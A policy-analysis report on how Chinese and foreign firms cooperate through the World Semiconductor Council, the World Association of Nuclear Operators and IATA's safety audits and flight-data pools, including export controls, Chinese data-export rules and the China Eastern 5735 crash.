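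A few small changes of wording may reflect politics. In Qingdao the council asked for "relaxed" immigration rules for science students and chip workers, while in Geneva it asked for "effective" ones. The American delegation would have found a request for looser immigration harder to defend at home, though other governments have also become stricter.

The Chinese association will host the next meeting, in Shanghai in May 2027.

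### What the cooperation delivers

The council's oldest joint project concerns perfluorinated compounds (PFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that chipmakers use to etch silicon and clean their equipment. The members aim to raise their PFC "reduction rate" from 82.6% in 2022 to 85% in 2030.

The 85% goal requires the members to improve the rate by only 2.4 percentage points, because it was already 82.6% when they set the goal. If the rate measures the share of potential emissions that factories prevent, the share that escapes would fall from 17.4% to 15%, or by about a seventh. Total emissions could still rise if the companies make many more chips. An earlier goal was stricter in this respect, because the members promised to cut emissions to at least 10% below a base year by 2010 even as production grew, according to CSRwire.

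The associations have also agreed to work on figures for "scope 2" emissions, which come from generating the electricity that factories buy. They planned to hold a mid-term review of a broader greenhouse gas goal in late 2026.

The World Semiconductor Council releases PFC results only as totals for all six associations' members, including their factories in other parts of the world, so the totals don't show whether Chinese plants emit more than American ones. This makes it easier for every association to take part and reduces the antitrust risk. But one region could miss the goal while another made up for it, without outsiders knowing. The commitment to report has also become a little weaker. In Qingdao the council wrote that it "will periodically publish" its progress, and later, in Geneva, that it "aims to share" it.

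Five of the six associations supply combined figures on workplace safety and health. Five also take part in a water project and have agreed on a common formula for the share of water that a factory reuses. They tested the formula on 2024 data and are now collecting 2025 data, along with figures on water use per unit of wafer area.

The World Semiconductor Council does not name the association missing from the safety data or the one missing from the water project, and they may be different associations. China's may not be either of them, since it contributes to the PFC figures, which are arguably just as sensitive.

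The associations agree most easily when they all want the same thing from governments. WTO members had long promised not to charge customs duties on data sent electronically. This matters to chipmakers because designs, software and manufacturing instructions constantly cross borders before a chip is made. The promise lapsed at the start of April 2026, and the American and Chinese associations jointly called in Geneva for its immediate return.

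They have also had some success on technical barriers to trade. In 2025 the council thanked customs authorities for clarifying how to classify certain packages that contain several chips, which affects the duty an importer pays. It also reported that some foreign companies had joined the cryptography group of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Western companies had wanted to join because the group's work affects which security products they can sell in China. The council gave GAMS some of the credit. That is plausible, since officials had discussed access to the group at GAMS for years, but the Chinese government may have had other reasons for allowing it.

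Progress on patents has been slower. The council wants comparable statistics on patent lawsuits in each region. In June 2026 it sent 34 people to discuss this and other subjects with 11 specialists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, according to JEITA. The two sides agreed to keep talking.

### Where the subsidy talks have stalled

Subsidies are the one serious dispute between governments that the council has tackled openly. In 2017 GAMS adopted the industry's guidelines on government support (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Agreement on Regional Support Guidelines Headlines Meeting of Global Semiconductor Industry, Governments*, 2017). Under these guidelines, support should be transparent, treat foreign companies fairly and not distort trade or investment.

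The council and GAMS then compared governments' support programs, reviewing 42 in two rounds and taking up 12 more in 2023. According to the council, this filled gaps left by the WTO, whose members are supposed to report their subsidies but often don't report them fully. Officials discussed the 12 programs in Berlin in 2024 and in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. The council's proposed agenda for Busan allowed 60 minutes to finish all 12, an average of five minutes each, so the reviews can't have been very thorough.

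In Qingdao the associations also agreed on two draft principles. The first would have governments report their grants, loans and share purchases in enough detail for others to judge the effect on trade. This would include money paid through investment funds or private bodies acting on official orders. The second would have companies that receive public money put a substantial amount of their own at risk, so that they build only what they expect to be profitable. The Chinese association's agreement was notable because state investment funds have paid for a good deal of China's chip industry. But these were only drafts, and the council needed GAMS to secure agreement on them. The Geneva statement a year later mentioned neither principle.

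By then the reviews were in doubt too. The World Semiconductor Council noted that GAMS had not indicated any plan for a subsidy workshop at its October 2026 meeting in Sapporo, Japan, although officials did plan a workshop on standards and regulations. The council said the difficulty was partly due to governments' "different understanding" of what counts as support. It asked governments to decide whether to finish reviewing the 12 programs, start on others or continue informally.

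The council did not blame a particular government, and China's is not the only one with a reason to lose interest. A government that spends billions on chip factories has less reason than before to want everyone's subsidies examined. According to JEITA, the Americans in Geneva described their subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that pays companies to build chip factories in the United States, and the Japanese described their chip funds.

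### What the associations say on their own

The words "export controls" do not appear in either joint statement. The council opposes actions that "disrupt trade" and asks for a predictable trade environment. This language could refer to American chip controls, Chinese limits on rare earths or ordinary tariffs. In Geneva, "individual associations" also pointed to supply chain weaknesses that government policies had sometimes made worse. With that attribution, the council could record the point without committing all six associations. JEITA came closer to mentioning export controls in its own account, which lists restrictive import and export rules among the developments the council is watching.

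The two associations are far more direct when they speak separately. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese association objected and urged Washington to return to discussions in the council and GAMS. The American association accepted the government's security goal but wanted narrowly targeted rules. In July 2023 it asked the government to consult the industry more before adding restrictions.

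The associations' sharpest exchange came in December 2024, after the US imposed another round of export controls. The Chinese association warned companies in China that American chips were no longer safe or reliable, and the American association called this inaccurate. Less than six months later, their delegations met in Qingdao.

The two associations also disagree about subsidies. The American association lobbied for the CHIPS Act. Companies that take money under the act must limit their expansion of advanced chipmaking in China, and the Chinese association called the law discriminatory. Both could cite the 2017 guidelines, the American association to object to Chinese state funds and the Chinese association to object to the conditions on American subsidies.

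The American association has been building separate supply-chain ties with allies. In 2024 it signed a cooperation memorandum with its Korean counterpart, with the US commerce secretary present, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-US Semiconductor Association MOU... Establishment of 'AI Semiconductor Innovation Center'*. The US State Department launched a larger grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains. It has 24 member countries, including Japan and South Korea but not China, and held a joint session with industry on June 25, 2026, two weeks after the council met in Geneva, Herald Business reported. The Chinese association has opposed earlier American efforts to coordinate with allies, such as the 2023 agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to limit exports of chipmaking equipment.

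### Does the council survive by avoiding the main dispute?

The American and Chinese associations have both asked Washington for restraint on chip export controls, so they could probably agree on a mild statement about them. But the American association would then be criticizing its own government alongside companies that Washington has blacklisted. The Japanese, Taiwanese and European associations would have a similar problem, because authorities in Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands also restrict exports. The statement would also achieve little, because the trade officials who attend GAMS can discuss a customs code but are unlikely to be able to bargain over national security.

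Avoiding disputes is only part of why the council has survived. Its members argued about Chinese taxes before China joined and about subsidies for years afterward. Those arguments did not break up the council, partly because the associations give up little by belonging. They share no secret technology and reveal figures only in combined form. Nobody can demand that the council expel one blacklisted company, because only national associations are members. Washington would have to object to the whole Chinese association, and the American association would then lose its seat in a forum it values. In 2019, the year Washington blacklisted Huawei, the American association's president, John Neuffer, called the council "unmatched by other sectors", according to Semiconductor Digest (2019).

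The council is therefore more likely to lose importance than to split. Subsidies gave American companies a strong reason to meet with Chinese ones, but governments may now move the work on subsidies to informal talks. That would leave the council with tariffs and customs rules, which still matter in an industry that sold $795.6 billion worth of chips in 2025. But the council has no part in deciding which chips and machines may go to China, and companies lobby their own governments about that.

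## How do nuclear operators inspect one another across political divides?

Companies that run nuclear power stations send engineers into one another's plants to look for weaknesses, so they reveal far more than chipmakers do through their associations. Chinese, American, Russian and Ukrainian operators all take part through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They remained members after the US government blacklisted China General Nuclear (CGN) in 2019 and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They have stayed mainly because they expect an accident at any plant to harm them all. US rules have also allowed this, because they restrict advice on running a reactor safely less tightly than designs for building one. The evidence that the reviews prevent accidents is weaker.

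### Why operators founded WANO

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material over much of Europe. It turned many people against nuclear power, even in countries with quite different reactors. Operators concluded that "an event at one plant impacted every plant", according to WANO's *Our history*.

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on May 15, 1989, while the Cold War still divided Europe. Nearly all of the 150 organizations that ran nuclear plants, in 31 countries, came to sign the charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". The founders also hoped to improve the industry's public image.

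Voters and governments tend to judge nuclear power as a whole, so an operator can't protect itself just by running its own plants well. For example, after a tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its own reactors that year. An operator therefore has a reason to help a badly run plant on the other side of the world. Helping carries little commercial risk, since a power company in Georgia doesn't compete for customers with one in Guangdong.

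The argument gives a bad operator less reason to accept criticism. Every operator benefits from the others' care, so any one might save money on safety and rely on the rest. WANO uses its reviews and pressure from other members to discourage this.

### How members choose a regional center

WANO is an English company with its main office in London, but its four regional centers do most of the work with members. A company may choose a center for its location or its particular expertise. Each center has its own governing board and three seats on WANO's global board, which go to the regional chair, the chief executive of the region's largest member and one other nominee, according to WANO's *Governance and structure*.

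Chinese companies have spread themselves across all four centers.

| Chinese operator | Center | Some of its plants |
|---|---|---|
| China General Nuclear (CGN) | Paris | Daya Bay, Taishan, Yangjiang |
| China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) | Tokyo | Qinshan, Fuqing, Sanmen |
| Jiangsu Nuclear Power, part of CNNC | Moscow | Tianwan |
| State Power Investment Corporation (SPIC) | Atlanta | Haiyang |
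| China Huaneng Group | Atlanta | Shidao Bay |

Reactor design explains some of these choices. Tianwan has eight reactors running or under construction, and six of them use a Russian design that experts at the Moscow centre know well. Haiyang has American-designed reactors and belongs to the Atlanta centre. But Sanmen uses the same American design and belongs to the Tokyo centre, so companies evidently consider other things too.

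Chinese operators belong to the same regional groups as foreign operators. WANO's Atlanta Centre lists SPIC and Huaneng alongside the largest American nuclear utilities. Chinese executives hold two seats on WANO's global board, one through the Moscow Centre and one through the Tokyo Centre.

### A peer review from start to finish

The team consists of WANO staff and people who do similar jobs at other companies' stations. They compare the station with WANO's performance objectives and criteria, which describe excellent work in areas such as operations, maintenance and radiation protection. These standards are deliberately higher than the legal minimum.

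Over two or three weeks, the reviewers watch staff work and interview them. If a technician works from memory instead of the written procedure, the team will want to know whether that is one person's lapse or a habit that managers tolerate. The team then writes up the station's strengths and "areas for improvement", according to WANO's *Peer review*. Unlike an airline audit, the review does not grant or withdraw a certificate.

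The station's senior managers receive the report in private, and WANO shares good practices with other members. A team returns after about two years to check progress, and the next full review takes place after four years. WANO also reviews company headquarters every six years, because a decision there, such as cutting the maintenance budget, can affect every plant the company owns.

WANO reviews new reactors before they start up. It carried out the first such reviews in 2003, at two Ukrainian plants. These reviews matter especially in China, which had 36 reactors under construction in 2026, about half the world's total, according to Shanghai News' *China's nuclear generation capacity increased by 87% in a decade* (2026).

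WANO has been trying to rely less on these occasional visits. A station can prepare for a review it knows is coming, and a lot can go wrong in the four years between reviews. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, Tom Mitchell, WANO's chairman until recently, described a change to more regular contact with members.

### What happens to a member that falls short

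Members are also supposed to report significant events at their plants so that others can avoid the same mistakes. WANO analyzes the reports and puts the lessons on a members-only website. The system depends on members' honesty, although a review team may later discover an event that a station chose not to report.

WANO can't fine a company or order it to shut down a reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, says WANO has no regulatory role and no direct association with governments. A struggling station can get a support mission, in which experts from other plants help with a particular problem. The station's chief executive also receives a confidential score after each review. In 2017 WANO's leadership told the EPRI Journal that it wanted chief executives to discuss their scores with one another, evidently hoping that embarrassment would encourage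 improvement.

Expelling an operator would be a poor punishment, because it would cut off a dangerous plant from the people trying to make it safer. At their 2024 general meeting in Abu Dhabi, WANO members promised that no member station would become isolated from the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*. That promise makes it easier to keep political rivals in WANO, but it also weakens any threat against a careless operator.

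American operators face more pressure at home through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry created INPO in December 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and WANO later copied many of its programs, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta center, whose director is an INPO vice president.

INPO's reviews are confidential too, but the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad review can cost a company money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut down a plant, also works closely with INPO, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. The American system suggests that a few outsiders can use the results of a review without destroying its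 candor. This would be much harder for WANO to arrange, because its members answer to regulators and insurers in more than 30 countries.

### Chinese operators' record and the Shanghai office

China's reactors score well on WANO's index, which combines indicators such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure into a score out of 100. In 2023, 33 of 54 Chinese units scored 100, according to *China Country Review* (2025) by WNTI, a trade body for nuclear transport. The review describes China's average as among the leading ones. *China's nuclear sector moves from catching up to global leadership* (2026), on the state-run website China.org.cn, goes further and says China's units have ranked first in the world for ten years in a row.

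Outsiders can't easily check either statement, because WANO doesn't publish each station's results. A high score is better evidence of smooth daily operation than of readiness for a rare disaster. Once most of a country's units have reached 100, the index can't distinguish excellent units from good ones.

Chinese engineers now give advice as well as receive it. Han Jie, a senior technician at Sanmen, went on a support mission to Vogtle, a plant in Georgia with reactors of the same American design. He helped fix long-standing equipment problems there, according to the China.org.cn article. This is a flattering account from a Chinese state outlet, and it doesn't specify whether WANO arranged the visit. But an American operator would have a practical reason to ask for Sanmen's help, given its experience with that design.

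In 2013, CNNC and WANO came up with the idea of a WANO center in Shanghai, which Chinese ministries and the city government supported, according to China Daily's *CNNC and WANO initiate fifth center in Shanghai* (2017). WANO's members voted in February 2019 to open a branch office there, planning to expand it into a support center and then a full regional center. The office has 68 staff and is at the support center stage, according to WANO's *Shanghai Office*.

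For now, WANO's Shanghai office is a branch of its London office. As a full center, it would presumably get its own governing board and three seats on the global board, which would give Chinese operators more influence. The change might also reduce contact between Chinese and foreign companies. If Chinese operators left the other four centers for Shanghai, they would mostly deal with one another, unless WANO kept bringing in reviewers from elsewhere.

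Such a move doesn't appear imminent. CNNC will host WANO's next general meeting in Shanghai in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). China Daily had expected Shanghai to host a WANO conference in 2021.

### The blacklisting of China General Nuclear

In August 2019 the US government put CGN on the Entity List, accusing it of trying to obtain advanced American nuclear technology for military use. CGN's position in WANO doesn't seem to have changed. Three months later WANO admitted the China Nuclear Energy Association as a member (Kearney, 2019, *Safety Group Signs Agreement With China Nuclear Energy Association*). In April 2020 WANO named a CGN manager, Zou Yongping, as one of three deputy directors of its Shanghai office (Dalton, 2020, *Safety Organisation Completes Registration Of China Branch Office*). WANO's *Paris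 Centre* still lists CGN in the highest membership category, and several of CGN's plants have their own memberships.

CGN still lets foreign experts into its plants. In 2025 its new San'ao station hosted a review team from nine countries, though the IAEA ran that review, not WANO.

Before the blacklisting, American prosecutors had indicted CGN in 2016, and the US government had tightened its nuclear export policy toward China in October 2018. Under the *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, the U.S. Department of Energy will normally approve new transfers of technology that makes Chinese reactors safer to operate, after checking the recipient and the safety benefit. It will normally refuse technology for small modular reactors and other advanced designs. This distinction matters a great deal for WANO. For CGN and its subsidiaries, however, the department presumes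 that it will refuse "any transfer".

The Energy Department's rules have no exemption for work on published standards, but they do offer two ways to give safety help without going through the full licensing process. eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* sets out the conditions:

- In a radiological emergency that seriously threatens people outside the plant, a company may help if it notifies the department and hears no objection within 48 hours. The department must also judge that nobody else can deal with the emergency.
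- For ordinary safety advice to an existing foreign reactor under international safeguards, the department must approve the activity in writing within 45 days. A company can't treat silence as permission.

The second kind of approval is also available for safety work at plants in the United States. According to LexBlog, the department's guidance gives the example of WANO members visiting American plants to compare practices. These provisions don't exclude CGN by name, but the department can still refuse approval, and its policy suggests that it usually would.

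A leak at CGN's Taishan plant tested the system in 2021. Framatome, the French company that had helped build the plant, told the US Energy Department in late May about a possible problem. On June 3 the company asked for permission to help with a reactor that was leaking fission gas, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, which drew on a CNN report. Five days later Framatome asked for a faster decision, warning of "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public".

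That alarming wording closely resembles the legal test for emergency help, so Framatome's lawyers may have chosen it with the test in mind. CGN shut down the reactor at the end of July to examine damaged fuel. A French company had needed to ask the US government before sharing certain information about a leaking reactor in China, and CGN's membership of WANO had not removed that requirement.

WANO could keep CGN as a member partly because WANO's reviews involve sharing little of the technology that the US government wants to protect. A reviewer can tell a shift supervisor that operators are ignoring alarms without explaining how to build a reactor. CGN also belongs to WANO's Paris center, which can draw on European experts when US rules make it difficult to send an American. It isn't publicly known whether Americans have stayed away from CGN's reviews since 2019.

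The other Chinese operators have had fewer restrictions on safety exchanges, but trade disputes affect them too. In 2025 the US Commerce Department suspended licenses to sell equipment to Chinese nuclear plants (Zaidi and Kagy, 2025, *US Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Parts Shipments to China*). SPIC and Huaneng still belong to the Atlanta center.

### Russian and Ukrainian operators since 2022

WANO faced a harder political problem in 2022, when Russian forces invaded Ukraine and occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. One member's government had seized another member's reactors, but WANO did not expel the Russian operator, Rosenergoatom. Rosenergoatom's head, Alexander Shutikov, sits on WANO's global board, and a former Rosenergoatom manager runs the Moscow center.

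Ukrainian operators could leave WANO's Moscow center without leaving WANO. The Chernobyl plant, a member of the Moscow center since 1989, received approval in July 2022 to move permanently to the Paris center, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022). Energoatom, which owns Ukraine's other nuclear plants, also belongs to the Paris center. Because WANO has regional centers, it did not have to choose between Ukrainian and Russian operators.

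At the Abu Dhabi meeting, members promised support to both Zaporizhzhia and Kursk, a plant in Russia near the fighting. Their resolution referred to "areas of military operations" and urged everyone to avoid actions that could cause an accident. This cautious wording helped WANO keep both its Russian and Ukrainian members, but Ukrainians might reasonably feel that it did too little to hold Russia responsible for occupying Zaporizhzhia.

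The Russian case is stronger evidence than CGN's that WANO can survive a political crisis. CGN's blacklisting restricted what some members could share with it, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave members a direct reason to want a Russian company out. In both cases, members apparently decided that the company's plants would be more dangerous outside WANO.

### Does peer review make plants safer?

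It is hard to measure how much WANO has improved safety. Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant is a member, according to a WANO presentation, so researchers can't compare members with similar companies that never joined. Regulators have also become stricter and equipment has improved since 1989. WANO could publish evidence that stations fixed the problems its reviewers found, but it keeps the details confidential.

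Fukushima is the clearest evidence of the system's limits. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power, belonged to WANO, yet the tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the backup power needed to cool its reactors. WANO's reviews dealt mainly with how people ran a station, so they were unlikely to reveal that the plant's designers had underestimated how high a tsunami could be.

After the accident, WANO set up a commission of 14 chief executives and other senior managers from 12 countries. WANO then shortened its target for reviewing each reactor from at least once every six years to at least once every four. It also added the headquarters reviews and the confidential scores, and gave its London office more power to make the regional centers apply the same standards. Reviewers also look at basic information about a plant's design, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

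These reforms addressed how often WANO reviewed plants and, to some extent, what it reviewed, but they did much less about secrecy. In 2014 WANO began to release some documents to the public, but only ones that revealed nothing sensitive about members. People who live near a plant still can't read its review. According to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), even companies preparing to open their first reactor may lack access to a database of pre-startup reviews because they haven't joined WANO yet.

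The need for candor may justify keeping a station's report private, but it hardly justifies withholding the lessons from a company about to start its first reactor. WANO could share them without naming the plant.

The reforms also left WANO unable to make a member act on a bad review. Japan's industry tried to deal with this at home. In 2012 it announced a new body modeled on INPO, with more authority than the Japanese group it replaced, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*.

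## How far do Chinese airlines share safety audits and flight data?

Chinese airlines routinely share safety audits with foreign partners, but they have stronger reasons to keep their flight data in China. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, requires its members to pass an audit that foreign airlines and regulators also use. Contributing to its pool of flight data is voluntary. China's aviation regulator already collects data from nearly every Chinese airliner, and Chinese law restricts sending some of it abroad. The main limits on sharing in aviation are Chinese, whereas American law set most of the limits in telecoms and nuclear power. The Chinese limits are strictest for accident data, such as the recordings from a China Eastern jet that crashed in 2022.

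### An audit that an airline can fail

IATA's Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) determines whether an airline appears on a public registry, unlike WANO's peer reviews of nuclear plants, which end in private advice. Auditors visit every two years to examine an airline's documents, procedures and working practices (AirlineRatings, *Understanding IOSA*). They use a manual of 916 standards (IATA, 2026). Many of these come from the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency (Lillywhite, *The future of safety-auditing*).

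An airline that falls short of any standard must correct the problem before it can join the registry, according to *IATA Operational Safety Audit*, an older guide. The auditors do not physically inspect aircraft, so they could approve a sound maintenance system without noticing a badly repaired plane.

IATA used to accredit outside firms to do the audits. The insurance broker Gallagher (2023) reported that IATA planned to phase out these firms and engage auditors directly from 2025. IATA has also begun to focus each audit on the airline's own risks. It conducted 229 such audits in 2025. On average, they found twice as many failures as conventional audits while checking fewer standards. The older audits may have spent too much time on standards that airlines rarely failed, or the new auditors may be stricter.

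Airlines have commercial reasons to accept all this. IATA has required IOSA registration for membership since 2006, and the three global airline alliances require it too, according to aviation.travel's *IATA Operational Safety Audit at World Safety and Operations Conference*. Air China belongs to one of these alliances and China Eastern to another. Many airlines also expect registration from a codeshare partner, an airline whose flights they sell under their own flight numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses IOSA when it approves American airlines' foreign codeshare partners. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), China's regulator, includes IOSA in its guidance on Chinese airlines' foreign partners, so officials in both countries can rely on the same audit.

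A partner can request the full report from IATA, but the audited airline must approve each release. IATA estimates that sharing reports has saved airlines more than 6,400 duplicate audits. The reports describe how an airline operates, so they probably contain little of the technology that US export rules restrict.

In May 2026 the registry listed 449 airlines, 94 of them outside IATA. IATA's fact sheet does not count them by country, but IATA members have to stay registered. IATA's *Passenger Standards Conference Accredited & Alternate Representatives* (2025) lists China Eastern, China Southern, China Express and China United among its voting members, so the registry should include at least these four Chinese airlines.

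### Do the audits prevent accidents?

Registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines (IATA, 2026). IATA believes the long-term difference demonstrates that its standards improve safety.

Comparing the accident rates of registered and unregistered airlines can't establish that IATA's audits prevent accidents. Airlines that seek registration tend to be larger and richer, with newer aircraft, and many fly between well-equipped airports under strict regulators. They would probably have fewer accidents even without the audits. Badly run airlines may also not apply because they expect to fail. Better evidence would come from following airlines before and after their first audit and comparing them with similar airlines that registered later.

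The accident counts are also too small for a single year to show reliably what registration achieves. Of the 51 accidents in 2025, registered airlines had 30 and IATA members had 21, according to IATA (2026). IATA requires its members to register, so nine of the 30 presumably involved registered airlines outside the association. IATA's published rates imply that those airlines made only about 1.5 million flights, so they had roughly six accidents per million, more than twice the rate of unregistered airlines. By the same calculation, they had just one accident in 2024.

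China's safety record is better than the audits could explain. North Asia, where China is by far the largest market, had 0.16 accidents per million flights in both 2024 and 2025. Xie (2026), in *Media Briefing*, lists the reasons, starting with strong oversight by CAAC and ending with support from IATA. Xie is IATA's regional vice president and has to work with CAAC, so the credit given to CAAC may be partly politeness. But an IATA official probably wouldn't understate the value of IATA's own audits.

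### How IATA pools flight data

Airliners record data such as speed, height and engine settings during each flight. Airlines study these recordings for signs of trouble, such as pilots who often approach a runway too fast. One airline's data can't show whether other airlines have the same problem, so IATA pools data from many airlines in a program called Flight Data eXchange.

A participating airline uploads its raw files to a secure account. IATA checks a sample of the flights against a common list of events, then merges the results into one database that does not identify the airlines, according to IATA's *Flight Data eXchange (FDX)*. The events include unstable approaches, warnings that an aircraft is too close to the ground, and alerts that tell pilots to avoid another plane. In return, the airline can compare its results, free of charge, with the combined figures for a region, an airport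 or operators of similar aircraft.

A second pool, Incident Data eXchange, collects written reports of incidents such as bird strikes and mishandled dangerous goods. IATA removes identities from these too and shows participants the combined trends.

The flight-data pool had 239 participants in June 2026, and the incident pool had 343, according to a paper that IATA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific regulators. IATA processed data from more than 9.5 million flights in 2025, about a quarter of the world's total. Pooling can reveal problems that nobody has noticed locally. For example, IATA staff saw a rise in collision-avoidance alerts at a major Latin American airport before people there did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Aircraft deliveries fall 30 per cent putting strain on safety* (2025).

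Airlines are much less willing to share data than to accept an audit. Only 133 of the 449 registered airlines take part in the flight-data pool, and only 165 in the incident pool. Some worry that the information could leak or that a court or regulator could use it against them. Removing names protects an airline from its competitors, but IATA receives the raw files first, so the airline still has to trust IATA.

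It is unclear which Chinese airlines, if any, take part in the flight-data pool. IATA's paper counts 68 participants from Asia and the Pacific but gives no separate figure for Chinese ones. It mentions a lack of participation in "some specific States", which it does not name, and calls the difficulty of sending data across borders a key constraint. That description would fit China, but it could also fit other countries.

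Chinese airlines do work with IATA on less sensitive data. Fifteen of them sent people to a forum in Beijing about sharing flight schedules, according to IATA's *Chinese Carriers Show Strong Support & Interest for Schedule Data Exchange Program* (2025). But airlines publish schedules anyway to sell tickets.

### What Chinese law lets an airline send abroad

Chinese rules on exporting data cover only "important data" and personal information, according to Global Times' *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025). A Chinese airline therefore has to decide whether its flight data legally count as important.

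CAAC's *民航领域数据分类分级要求* (2025), an industry standard in force since August 2025, divides aviation data into core, important and general. It classes data as important if a leak or damage could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. Examples of important data include flight-recorder data, cockpit recordings and aircraft-health data connected with an accident. Air China, China Eastern and China Southern all helped draft the standard. It only partly shows how far Chinese airlines share safety audits and flight data.

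Data from ordinary flights are harder to classify. Airlines should raise the grade of data on an aircraft's position, path, speed or height if the data are more precise than a limit set by the regulator, but the standard's example leaves the limits blank. Removing identities can lower the grade, and merging several airlines' data can raise it. If several factors are relevant, the airline has to use the highest grade that applies. IATA removes identities and merges data, but only after the airline has uploaded its raw files.

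Beijing's city government set clearer rules for companies in its free-trade zone. Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) required a government security assessment before accident recordings could leave China. It did not list routine flight data, and companies in such zones can generally export unlisted data without an assessment. In May 2026 the city issued a new edition and extended the system beyond the zone, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026). This could make it easier for Beijing-based airlines such as Air China to share data.

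So Chinese law probably allows a Chinese airline to send IATA its routine flight data. But the airline would risk trouble with the government if it misjudged the data's grade, and it would gain only a set of free comparisons. A cautious state-owned company might well decide not to send the data.

### The Chinese regulator's own exchange

Chinese airlines also need IATA's pool less because CAAC runs a large one. *Big Data Ensures the Safety Development of China Civil Aviation* (Yu, 2019) reports that in November 2019 CAAC's pool was receiving data from more than 3,700 aircraft and over 16,000 flights a day. That is nearly six million flights a year, or about 60% of the number IATA processed worldwide in 2025. CAAC monitored over 98% of Chinese airlines' flights.

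CAAC's computers check each flight for 75 kinds of event and mark the most serious as "red events", of which there were 647 in 2018. CAAC staff compare each one with the incident reports that airlines have filed, and if there is no matching report, regional officials and the airline investigate. This comparison also detects airlines that fail to report their own mistakes. China's Ministry of Transport's rules require an airline to telephone the regulator immediately after an emergency and file a written report within 12 hours, or 24 if it happened abroad (*交通运输部关于修改〈民用航空安全信息管理规定〉的决定*, 2022).

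CAAC gets almost complete coverage because it can order airlines to take part and knows which airline flew each flight. IATA gets only what airlines volunteer, but they have less reason to fear punishment for what they share. Compulsion works well for automatic recordings, which leave little to hide, but less well for what only a pilot or mechanic would know, since people may keep quiet if they could lose their job for reporting it.

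The Chinese system has produced practical results. Its analysts studied false or unexpected terrain warnings at Cangyuan airport in southwestern China, warned airlines about them and urged equipment makers to correct their maps. Airlines can look at data and reports on CAAC's website, but this mainly helps Chinese airlines learn from one another. A foreign airline that flies to Kunming can't benefit from a pattern CAAC has found there unless CAAC tells it.

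More recent rules strengthen the government's access to airline data. Under CAAC's *民航数据管理办法（试行）* (2025), airlines must supply the data that officials need for their legal duties to a national platform. If an airline refuses, CAAC can order it to comply. Data transfers abroad must strictly follow the law.

### COMAC's place in these exchanges

Chinese airlines mostly fly Boeing and Airbus planes. The Chinese manufacturer COMAC makes the C919, which competes with the Boeing 737, and a smaller regional jet, the C909. At the end of 2025, China had 31 C919s and 164 C909s among 4,574 registered aircraft, according to Xie.

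COMAC depends on foreign companies for important parts, including the C919's engines, which come from CFM International, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. In 2025 the US government suspended licenses to supply COMAC with engine technology during a trade dispute, then restored them within weeks. CAAC certified the C919 in 2022, but airlines elsewhere generally can't fly it until their own regulators accept it too. Europe's aviation regulator has been examining the aircraft for years, and its head said in 2025 that approval would take another three to six years.

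This certification work gives foreign experts a much closer look at COMAC's engineering than IATA does. IOSA examines airlines, not manufacturers. The incident pool accepts airlines, ground-handling companies and airports, so COMAC couldn't join it as a planemaker. Airlines that fly the C919 could contribute data on it, but nearly all of the 31 C919s belong to a few Chinese airlines, so removing the airlines' names would do little to hide whose flights the data came from.

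### The crash of China Eastern flight 5735

On March 21, 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from 29,000 feet and hit a mountain, killing all 132 people on board. It was China's deadliest air disaster in decades.

Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the aircraft can send a representative. The lead country has to send a preliminary report to ICAO and the other countries involved within 30 days. It should publish a final report within 12 months "if possible", and if it can't, it must publish a statement on each anniversary of the crash.

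China therefore led the investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because the aircraft and engines were American, and it helped analyze the damaged recorders. CAAC published interim reports between 2022 and 2024 that gave no cause and called the crash "very complicated and very rare", according to Aviation Today. China cited national security for withholding the full report, according to *Pilots shut off both engines before China Eastern 737 crash*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing.

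The most important evidence became public in early May 2026, when the NTSB released documents in response to a request under American freedom of information law. A private Chinese citizen made the request, according to American Courant, a little-known news site. The flight data show that both engines' fuel switches moved to "cutoff" at the same moment, as Regan reported for CNN. The NTSB found no technical fault that would explain the crash, according to Chen and Broderick's *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash*. The flight-data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, so it did not capture the rest of the dive.

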